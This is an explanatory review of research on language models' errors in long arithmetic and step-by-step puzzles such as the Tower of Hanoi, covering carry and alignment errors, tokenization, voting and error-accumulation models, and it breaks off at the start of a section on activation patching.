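Models trained to reason do much better on altered questions, but the early ones were inconsistent. Nezhurina and colleagues tested several on a version of the Alice puzzle about friends instead of siblings. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500 but 59% on this puzzle, and its score varied widely between the puzzle's six versions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied much less between versions.

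o3-mini made about as many mistakes on school problems when the numbers were larger. Shrestha and colleagues gave it 100 questions at each level and counted four to six logic mistakes each time, compared with five on the originals, and never more than two arithmetic mistakes. Its average reply grew from 253 tokens on the originals to 288 with new numbers of the same length and 580 with the largest numbers. Larger numbers take more tokens to write and more steps to work out, so only the first increase is a possible sign of familiarity with the original questions.

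These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so o1-preview's 77% on questions with irrelevant clauses doesn't show what a model from late 2026 would score. Humanity's First Exam is more recent and its close variants test something similar, but most of the mistakes there were in reading pictures. Changing the numbers in written school problems probably now lowers the best models' scores very little.

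## Adding and multiplying long numbers

There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to pair two 20-digit numbers, so almost none of these sums can have appeared in any training text. A model may have memorised that 7 + 5 is 12, but it has to calculate the answer to a long sum, so its mistakes on long sums show how it calculates.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested models on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Each model received every sum once, with the instruction "Write just the answer." The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

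Every model without code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. The team ignored commas and accepted any reply that contained the right answer, so strict marking can't explain these results.

### Shifted numbers and wrong carries

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had been shifted left or right. For example, 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456, or 5,679,006. The team counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

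In a close-carry error, the model misjudges whether to carry from a column that totals 9 or 10, including anything carried into it. In 351 + 242 = 593, the tens column totals 9, so nothing carries. A model that carries anyway gives an answer starting with 6. In 351 + 252 = 603, the tens column totals 10, and a model that misses the carry gives an answer starting with 5.

People usually add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carry into that digit before writing the columns that produce it. When a column totals 9 or 10, an error of one can change whether there is a carry.

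The team looked only at the first wrong digit in each answer. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a randomly chosen wrong digit in a random column would fit the definition only about 2% of the time.

| Model | Errors that fit either description | Digits per token | Usual shift when misaligned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
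| GPT-4o | 77.5% | Up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Up to 3 | Varied, in both directions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. More than a third of GPT-5's errors were neither type. The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers and don't measure how often it was wrong. Some models also produced runaway answers, occasionally thousands of digits long.

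### Tokens of three digits

GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits, starting from the left. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The leftover 7 changes the value of every group before it, so the token 123 stands for 123,000 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second.

If the length is divisible by three, no digits are left over. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at those lengths, particularly on long sums, so it sometimes did better on a longer sum than on a slightly shorter one. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also group digits in threes, and their misalignment rates followed the same three-digit cycle. The Gemini and Gemma models, which process one digit at a time, showed no such cycle. In every model except GPT-5, the usual shift was also one full token long.

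These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone can't prove that tokens are the cause. Bie and colleagues cite a more direct experiment from 2024, in which Singh and Strouse put separators into the numbers to make GPT-4 group digits from the right. This improved GPT-4's accuracy on the same sums. The models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so reading numbers that way isn't obviously better.

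When a model misaligns the numbers, the first digits of its answer are usually correct for the misaligned sum. It has evidently added the digits properly, so the error looks more like a fault at one step than the lack of any method. The misalignment is also partly predictable from the length of the numbers.

### Slips at close carries

Close-carry errors look more like chance. Bie and colleagues modelled them by supposing that a model gets every other column right and fails at each close carry with the same probability $p$, whatever happened at the earlier ones. For a sum with $n$ close carries,

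$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-p)^n.$$

With $p$ = 0.02 and $n$ = 15, the model gets about 74% of sums right.

To test this, the team used sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and left out any that a model got wrong in some other way. They chose $p$ to match each model's error rate on these sums, so matching that rate was not evidence for the formula. They tested whether the formula predicted where the first error fell. It gives a probability of $p(1-p)^i$ that a model gets $i$ close carries right and then fails on the next. At $p$ = 0.02, the first error should fall on the first close carry in 2% of sums and on the fifteenth in 1.5%, so first errors should be spread almost evenly from left to right.

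They often were, and the formula fitted Gemma 3 27B particularly well. The formula was less accurate at the right-hand end of the sum, where several models made fewer mistakes at the last close carry than it predicts. This matches a general rise in accuracy on the lowest digits.

The test can detect only fairly large departures from the formula. Roughly 450 of the 10,000 sums have exactly 15 close carries. A model with $p$ = 0.02 would make an error in fewer than 120 of them, or about eight errors for each position.

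*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence, from sums of different lengths, that the error rate per step is not constant. The researchers tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet, without tools, on addition and two other repetitive tasks. If each step failed with the same probability, accuracy would fall exponentially as the task got longer. Accuracy fell faster than that in all 19 combinations of model and task.

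Both results can be true, because Bie and colleagues compared positions within sums of similar length, while Hou and colleagues compared sums of different lengths. A model might fail at 1% of close carries in short sums and 3% in long ones, with its errors spread evenly across positions in both. Hou and colleagues infer that earlier steps affect later ones, but an error rate that rises with length would produce the same curve even if the errors within each answer were independent. Hou and colleagues also put ten problems in each prompt, so longer numbers made the prompt much longer, and they counted every kind of wrong answer, including misalignments.

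The number of carries is also a poor predictor of difficulty. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), sums with a carry running through every column were the easiest of the specially built sets, with accuracy between 96.8% and 100%. The hardest set, with accuracy between 65.6% and 73.8%, had digits that suggested a long run of carries without producing one. The paper notes that some of the long-carry problems were less varied than the others, so they may have been easy because their pattern was regular.

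### Whether a slip would recur

Errors that look random across columns may still recur every time someone asks the same question. Suppose a program adds perfectly, except that it wrongly carries a 1 out of a column totalling 9 if the next column to the right also totals 9. On random sums, it will get about one close carry in 20 wrong. Because the digits are random, its errors will be scattered along the numbers much as the formula predicts. But the program contains no randomness, so it will always give the same wrong answer to the same sum.

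There is some evidence that models behave a little like this program. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums, each adding three 10-digit numbers. For each column, they calculated the value arriving from the right as a decimal. In 351 + 248, the tens and the units both total 9, so the value arriving at the hundreds column is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99. The correct carry is the whole-number part, which here is 0.

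Qwen3-4B's off-by-one errors clustered where this value was close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues fitted the pattern fairly well (R² = 0.80) by assuming that the model estimates the value with random noise (standard deviation about 0.05) and then rounds down. Noise of that size would cause a wrong carry 42% of the time when the value is 0.99, 8% when it is 0.93 and almost never when it is 0.63. In 351 + 242 the value is 0.93, so the two sums have very different risks even though the tens column totals 9 in both. A single $p$ for all close carries therefore averages over easy and hard cases.

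The "noise" here is variation between sums and columns, not between repeated replies to one sum. The 42% error rate for the close carry at 0.99 could mean that the carry goes wrong in 42% of replies to the same sum, or in every reply to 42% of such sums.

This difference determines whether asking again can fix the errors. If a model with $p$ = 0.02 slips at random in each reply, it will get every 15-carry sum right about 74% of the time, and its wrong answers will be spread over many different columns. A majority vote over repeated replies will then correct nearly all of them. If its slips are fixed, it will get the same 74% of the sums right every time and the rest wrong every time, so voting won't help. Bie and colleagues sent each sum only once, so their results can't be used to tell these cases apart.

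The missing experiment is to choose a sum that the model got wrong, send the same prompt 100 times with random sampling on, and record the column of the first mistake in each reply. If the mistake moves around and most replies are right, the original error was an unlucky draw. If the mistake stays in one column and the same wrong digit is the most common one there, the error is systematic. A mistake that stays in one column but appears in only 40% of replies would suggest that the model gives right and wrong digits similar probabilities there, as Wen and colleagues' results might lead one to expect. With an open model such as Gemma 3 27B, a researcher could also read the probability of each digit directly. The same experiment would show whether misalignments recur. Their link with token length makes this more likely but doesn't prove it.

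### First and last digits of a product

To get the last digit of 592 × 392, you only need to multiply 2 by 2. The first digit is harder because it can depend on the whole calculation. For instance, 316 × 316 is 99,856, while 317 × 317 is 100,489. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, found that models did well on the first digit but badly on the last.

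The researchers tested Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, with two worked examples in the prompt and no written steps. The next table gives the average probability of the correct digit for products of two 5-digit numbers. For the last column, the researchers supplied all the correct digits before the final digit.

| Model | First digit | Last digit | Last digit, after the correct earlier digits |
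| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama 2-13B | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.55 |

Gambardella and colleagues suggest that the models round the numbers first. Rounding 592 × 392 to 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064. This shortcut would fail on 317 × 317, where rounding gives 90,000 but the correct answer is 100,489.

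Errors in the last digit are harder to explain, since it doesn't depend on the digits before it. The team suggests that a model may detect that its answer has gone wrong and then keep making mistakes. A simpler explanation for at least part of the problem may be that the model loses its place. On 592 × 392, both Llama models most often ended the number where the sixth digit should have been. They may have been able to multiply 2 by 2 but failed to identify when that step was due.

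Each average comes from only ten problems. The variation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so the figures don't measure how often a normal model would give each answer if asked the same question repeatedly.

Larger models mostly get the last digit right, at least on short products. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested Qwen2.5 models on every product up to 99 × 99 using greedy decoding. In the smallest model, 58% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 no greater than 100, so their last digit was right. In the largest model, 90% were.

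GPT-5.2, answering directly, got every product right up to 126 × 126. It then gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414. The last step of this long multiplication is 10,160 + 254, and forgetting to carry from the tens column gives 10,314. One answer can't show that GPT-5.2 was doing long multiplication, but the error looks much more like a slip in a calculation than a remembered number.

Sato also argues that larger models rely less on memorised products. The correlation between a product's frequency in web text and the model's success fell from 0.27 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.04 in the largest. Much of that fall occurred simply because the largest model got only 141 of 9,801 products wrong. Even if those had been the 141 rarest products, the correlation could have reached only about 0.21, whereas the smallest model's could have reached 0.86. The measured correlation is 31% of the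 maximum for the smallest model and 18% for the largest, so reliance on memory probably did fall, but by much less than the raw correlations did.

The errors of small models can follow stranger patterns. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 products to calculate, again with greedy decoding. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random wrong digits. Its wrong answers were off by an average of just 1.1%, so they were usually about the right size, much as the Llama models had the right first digit.

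Noise near a carry boundary didn't explain these errors. Wen and colleagues' formula fitted them worse than a flat line, perhaps because multiplication adds up several partial products and produces much larger carries. The odd-or-even pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it doesn't hold for language models in general. In Qwen3.5-2B, though, the pattern shows that the wrong digits aren't arbitrary guesses.

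### Long numbers in late 2026

Models do far better if they can work through the steps before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared the lowest and highest reasoning settings, and required the first 15 significant digits to be correct. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 76.6% at the lowest setting to 98.4% at the highest on addition, and from 14.2% to 97.8% on multiplication. Most of its wrong products at the lowest setting therefore weren't due to an inability to multiply. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved much less on multiplication, from 20.6% to 42.2%.

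The newest models start to fail only on very large sums. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 problems without tools on 31 October 2026, most of them with reasoning at a high setting. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three were perfect on sums of up to 100 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits. The next table shows where they failed.

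| Model | 300-digit sums right, of 20 | 1,000-digit sums right, of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18 | 9 |

Nine of Gemini's 13 failures came from running out of the 32,768 tokens allowed for each reply. Most of the open models' errors had the same cause, so those scores partly measure how many tokens a model uses to reach an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished well within the limit, and their wrong answers looked like their right ones. Each wrong answer had between 1 and 637 incorrect digits. A single incorrect digit is consistent with a local slip, while hundreds could come from losing one digit and shifting the rest.

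A 1,000-digit sum has nearly 200 close carries. Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 out of 20 sums of that length right. If all its failures were independent carry slips, it made about one slip in every 1,200 close carries. Mohsenvand ran each problem only once, so the newest results also do not show whether the same slip would recur.

Mohsenvand's own system got all 220 problems right by changing the model's input. Ordinary software gives a small model three cells of a written sum at a time, and the model, trained on these steps, supplies the digit and the carry. There are only 2,446 possible three-cell inputs, so Mohsenvand could check every one. If the model is right on all of them and the software moves through the sum correctly, errors can't build up as the numbers get longer. The same small model got at most 23 of the 220 right without this training and software.

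Most users can get a similar benefit from a calculator or a few lines of code. In the Google test, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python program and did much better than the other models. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly.

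## The Tower of Hanoi and other long puzzles

Solving some puzzles, like adding long numbers, means repeating a simple step many times. The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The rules don't change with the number of disks, and a method that works for three disks also works for ten.

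### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi became well-known evidence for the view that reasoning models can't really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and some related models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, all adjustable in size. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping into a single gap, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World is the stacking exercise that Kambhampati had used.

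The team collected 25 replies from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per reply. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, worse on medium ones, and equally badly on the largest.

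As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought. But near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Their accuracy didn't improve when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models were bad at both finding the steps and carrying them out.

The experiment with supplied algorithms is weaker evidence than it seems. Many programming courses teach the Hanoi algorithm, so the models probably knew it already. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, but there they supplied only a search algorithm, which tries each legal move and backs up from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution.

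The position of the models' first mistakes is a better reason to doubt that they were applying one method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, because the 10 smallest disks have to move to the same peg first. So those early moves should have been equally easy in both puzzles.

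Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved five disks almost every time, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar claim, that models handle multi-step problems by matching pieces of computation from their training, without a general method for combining them. But the Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule that gives the next move, whereas River Crossing requires a search among many possible boatloads.

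### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The paper drew replies within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. The Apple team had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen also objected that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which can be much harder to find than a longer one, although the simulator accepted either.

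Lawsen mainly blamed the length of the answers. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most. Models failed well before that, which Lawsen thought was because they cut long answers short. In one reply posted by a Twitter user, a model stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve 15 disks instead of a list of moves, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and a model could have memorised such a common program, but the result shows that a model that fails to list the moves may still know the method.

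In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, and that the first Hanoi mistake usually came early. With eight disks, the first mistake came at around move 40 or 50 of 255, far too soon for the output limit to be the cause.

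Lawsen also noted that small error rates compound over a long output. The effect is especially strong in the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so, if slips are independent, roughly squares the chance of getting them all right. A model that solves six disks 90% of the time would solve seven about 81% of the time, eight 65%, nine 43%, ten 18% and eleven 3%. On a graph this looks like a collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

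How steeply accuracy falls is therefore poor evidence of why it falls. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, treat an abrupt fall as a sign of pattern matching and a gradual one as a sign of real reasoning. But they also give a formula for independent slips in the Tower of Hanoi, and under that formula accuracy falls sharply even when the model's method is sound.

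To test whether random token choice caused the failures, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0. It never solved the eight-disk puzzle, compared with 18.2% of the time when sampling at random. On Blocks World with four blocks, it solved none at temperature 0 and 44.1% with sampling. Random sampling therefore didn't cause the collapse and even delayed it. The experiment doesn't rule out slips, though, since a model can make the same slip every time. There was also only one eight-disk puzzle, with a fixed start and goal, so apart from rounding effects, the score at temperature 0 reflects a single answer. With sampling, 18.2% could be enough for the correct solution to win a vote if the wrong replies all contained different lists of moves.

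Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* treated the Apple results as bad news for language models because Herb Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. It conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. People who make a mistake somewhere in the 255 moves required usually understand the rules, so a wrong list of moves does not by itself show that a model lacks the method.

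### One move at a time

Asking for only a few moves at a time doesn't prevent failure, which suggests that the length of the output isn't the main problem. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each prompt from the position the model had reached in the last one. In ten trials for each number of disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and struggled with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

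These results are evidence that output limits don't fully explain the failures. But splitting up the answer doesn't reduce the number of moves that all have to be right. It may also make some moves harder, because a model that starts in the middle has to work out how far the solution has got.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got very different results on River Crossing when they used only puzzles that have a solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take nearly 200 crossings. It had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, so a long solution is not necessarily hard to find or carry out. The large puzzle is easy because two pairs can repeatedly cross together and send one pair back with the boat, which never leaves an actor without their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such simple pattern works, and there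 are few ways to succeed.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further and used a separate prompt for every single move. They sampled several replies to each prompt, threw out those with warning signs such as the wrong format, and accepted a move once it was $k$ votes ahead of any other. If the right move has probability $p$ and has only one competitor, it wins with probability

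$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. With $p$ = 0.99, requiring a lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of completing them all without an error, while requiring a lead of four would give a 99% chance. Their system completed more than a million moves without an error, using a fairly small model with no special training in reasoning. Voting can only achieve this if the right move is the most common reply at practically every position, so the model's mistakes on single moves were mostly due to sampling variation.

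In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and asked for one move per prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% at every step. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but at a few positions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 gave a wrong move more than half the time.

The next table shows how often GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, completed the puzzle in 50 runs. For the vote, a move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. The last column is for voting with a form of lookahead. When the first replies disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves from the current position and eight from the previous one, and each continuation counted as a vote.

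| Checkers of each colour | Moves needed | One reply per move | Vote on each move | Vote with lookahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Voting solved the puzzle with 16 checkers in 96% of runs but never solved the shorter one with 15, so length can't be the main cause of these failures. The errors were systematic, since GPT-5.2 kept making the same wrong moves at the same positions. Different models got stuck at different positions, which suggests the moves weren't especially hard in themselves. GPT-5.2 usually got past those positions when it planned several moves at once, so it had a method that worked at almost every step but failed at particular ones.

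### Small errors that add up

The independent-slip formula treats each step as a separate chance to go wrong. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose instead that many small errors build up until they change a token. They trace these errors to attention, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets in computing the next one.

A model needs only two digits and a carry to add one column of a sum. A real network may also give a little weight to the other digits, though ideally it would give them none. Each irrelevant token then pushes the network's internal result slightly away from the correct value. If the total deviation is small, the model still writes the correct token, because it picks the token closest to its result, just as 6.9 rounds to 7 as the nearest whole number. If the deviation passes a threshold $\tau$, the model writes the wrong token.

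Raju and Netrapalli consider the largest deviation that occurs while the model writes an answer. They split it into parts $E_1, \ldots, E_q$, one for each direction in which the result could plausibly drift towards a wrong token. The accuracy $a$ is the probability that the total deviation stays below the threshold:

$$a = P\left(E_1^2 + \cdots + E_q^2 < \tau^2\right)$$

They assume that each part follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $\sigma c$, where $c$ is the length of the task. The deviation grows in proportion to length because the same few tokens, such as the ten digits, recur and push in the same direction. If their effects were unrelated, they would partly cancel and the deviation would grow only with the square root of $c$.

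The noise rate $r$ is defined as $q\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which makes $rc^2$ the average squared deviation divided by the squared threshold. The accuracy is then

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right), \qquad \gamma(x,y) = \int_0^y t^{x-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

where $\Gamma(x)$ is the same integral taken to infinity. With two error directions, the formula simplifies to

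$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

The next table compares this version, at $r$ = 0.0001, with independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy at length 100.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Independent slips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

With accumulated noise, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer, which could look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. At very large lengths, accuracy falls more slowly than it would with independent slips. In this example, doubling the length at that point cuts accuracy to about a quarter of its previous value, while with independent slips, doubling the length squares the accuracy.

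### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on, using about 200,000 different prompts. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, picking non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, three kinds of addition, and multiplication. They usually ran 200 prompts at each length and fitted $r$ and $q$ separately for each model and task.

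For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give the first $c$ moves with ten disks. The disks were numbered in random order so that the model couldn't recite a memorised list of moves, and the prompt supplied a rule for choosing each move. The model writes the move's number in binary, and the position of the last 1, counted from the right, gives the disk to move. For example, move 6 is 110 in binary, and its last 1 is second from the right, so the second-smallest disk moves. The prompt also gave the order in which each disk visits the pegs.

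The task required no search or planning, but accuracy still fell as the list of moves got longer, and the formula fitted the fall well. The fitted values imply that accuracy drops to roughly 60% at 34 moves for DeepSeek R1, 62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raju and Netrapalli take the formula's good fit as evidence that small errors had built up and that the models' reasoning hadn't collapsed. They make a similar argument against *Faith and Fate*, because the formula also fitted results on two tasks that paper had studied, multiplication and picking non-adjacent numbers.

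Familiarity may still have helped with the ordinary version of the puzzle, because its standard sequence of moves is common in training text. The fitted curve gives DeepSeek R1 well under a 1% chance of getting 255 moves right, yet in Apple's test the model solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which need at least 255 moves. But the random numbering and the binary rule also add work, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to memory.

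The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would break their assumption that one slightly faulty procedure produces all the answers. To check, they wrote a prompt that required the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them up, add each pair, handle the carries and reverse the result. For 123 + 4567, the pairs are (3,7), (2,6), (1,5) and (0,4), and the answer is 4690. With this prompt, the formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro as well.

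That was a fair test, because the formula could have failed again. But the new prompt also made the model line up the digits explicitly, and misaligned numbers were one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's most common errors in the Google study of long sums. The new prompt may have worked because it prevented that error, whether or not the model had been switching between methods.

If attention to irrelevant tokens causes mistakes, labelling each digit with its place should help. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 7869 became $7x^3 + 8x^2 + 6x + 9$. They tested it on products of 7869 and numbers of different lengths. With this prompt, the length at which Flash got about 60% of the products right rose from 7 digits to 16, by the fitted values, and Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro without the labels. The result fits their theory, but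 the prompt also changed the method of multiplication and included an instruction to check the conversions carefully, and either of these changes could also have helped.

### Other explanations for the same curve

The good fit is evidence against the idea that models make independent slips at a constant rate, which Raju and Netrapalli say did not fit their data well. It also agrees with Hou and colleagues' finding that accuracy on repetitive tasks falls faster than exponentially. It is much weaker evidence that noise in attention is the cause, because Raju and Netrapalli measured only the accuracy of the answers, not the attention inside the models.

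Other causes can produce the same accuracy curve. In the formula, a prompt's deviation is its length multiplied by a random amount, and the model fails if the deviation exceeds the threshold. This is mathematically the same as drawing a random maximum length for each prompt and having the model fail if the prompt is longer. Attention noise could set these limits, but losing track of the position in a list or forgetting an earlier result would give the same curve if the limits had the same distribution.

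Raju and Netrapalli found that the data fitted about equally well whether the deviation grew in proportion to length or with its square root, so the fits don't show how the errors add up. They preferred proportional growth because it gave smaller values of $q$, which are easier to interpret as a number of plausible wrong tokens. Even so, on the chain of multiplications and additions $q$ was 13.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On addition with the imposed method it was 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is hard to interpret as a number of tokens, so $q$ may be little more than a number that adjusts the shape of the curve.

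The formula also doesn't show whether asking again would help. The bell curve describes how deviations vary between inputs, so a particular sum might produce a large deviation every time. Hägele and colleagues, by contrast, measured variance between repeated replies. Raju and Netrapalli argue that temperature plays no role in their analysis, because the network's result is fixed before the sampling program picks a token. That is true for one token, but in a long chain of thought, randomly picked tokens affect later ones. The accuracies they measured therefore probably combine question variation with decoding variation.

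A formula based only on length can't explain every failure either. Checker Jumping wasn't among the eight tasks, and GPT-5.2's results on it went up and down as the puzzle grew. Accumulated noise plausibly explains failures on long tasks where every step is about equally easy, but it doesn't predict that a model will fail repeatedly at one position and then handle the next hundred without trouble.

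### Newer models

In 2025, a small open model could still fail the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B made its first illegal move at move 23 and continued to move 63, where its output stated that all the disks had reached the last peg. Solving the puzzle with seven disks takes at least 127 moves.

The strengths of larger models varied by puzzle. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, getting about 80% of its answers right, and it kept solving Checker Jumping at higher levels than the other models could. But it failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were also much more reliable than the others on River Crossing.

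On planning tasks more generally, the best models have caught up with specialised software. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks modelled on a recent international planning competition, so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planner, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. Models that could only retrieve old plans probably wouldn't do this well.

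All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly added most pairs of 1,000-digit numbers without tools, a task that takes about as many steps as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. The two models can probably solve puzzles well beyond the seven or eight disks at which the models Apple tested began to fail.

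## What happens inside a model that does arithmetic

The experiments described so far measured only the models' answers, so several explanations often fitted the same result. Researchers with access to a network can also record and change the numbers inside it as it computes an answer. This has shown in some detail how models do short sums, and in a few cases it has shown directly how they go wrong.

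### Changing and reading activations

A language model's network is a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token to another, and thousands of small units called neurons respond to patterns in that information. Each neuron's response is a number called its activation, which raises or lowers the scores of particular output tokens, directly or through later layers.

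To find the parts that matter for an answer, researchers use activation patching. They might give the model 226 − 68, whose answer is 158, but replace the activation of one part with the value it had on 21 + 17, whose answer is 38. If 158 then becomes less likely or 38 more likely, that part helps to produce the answer. One measure of the effect is

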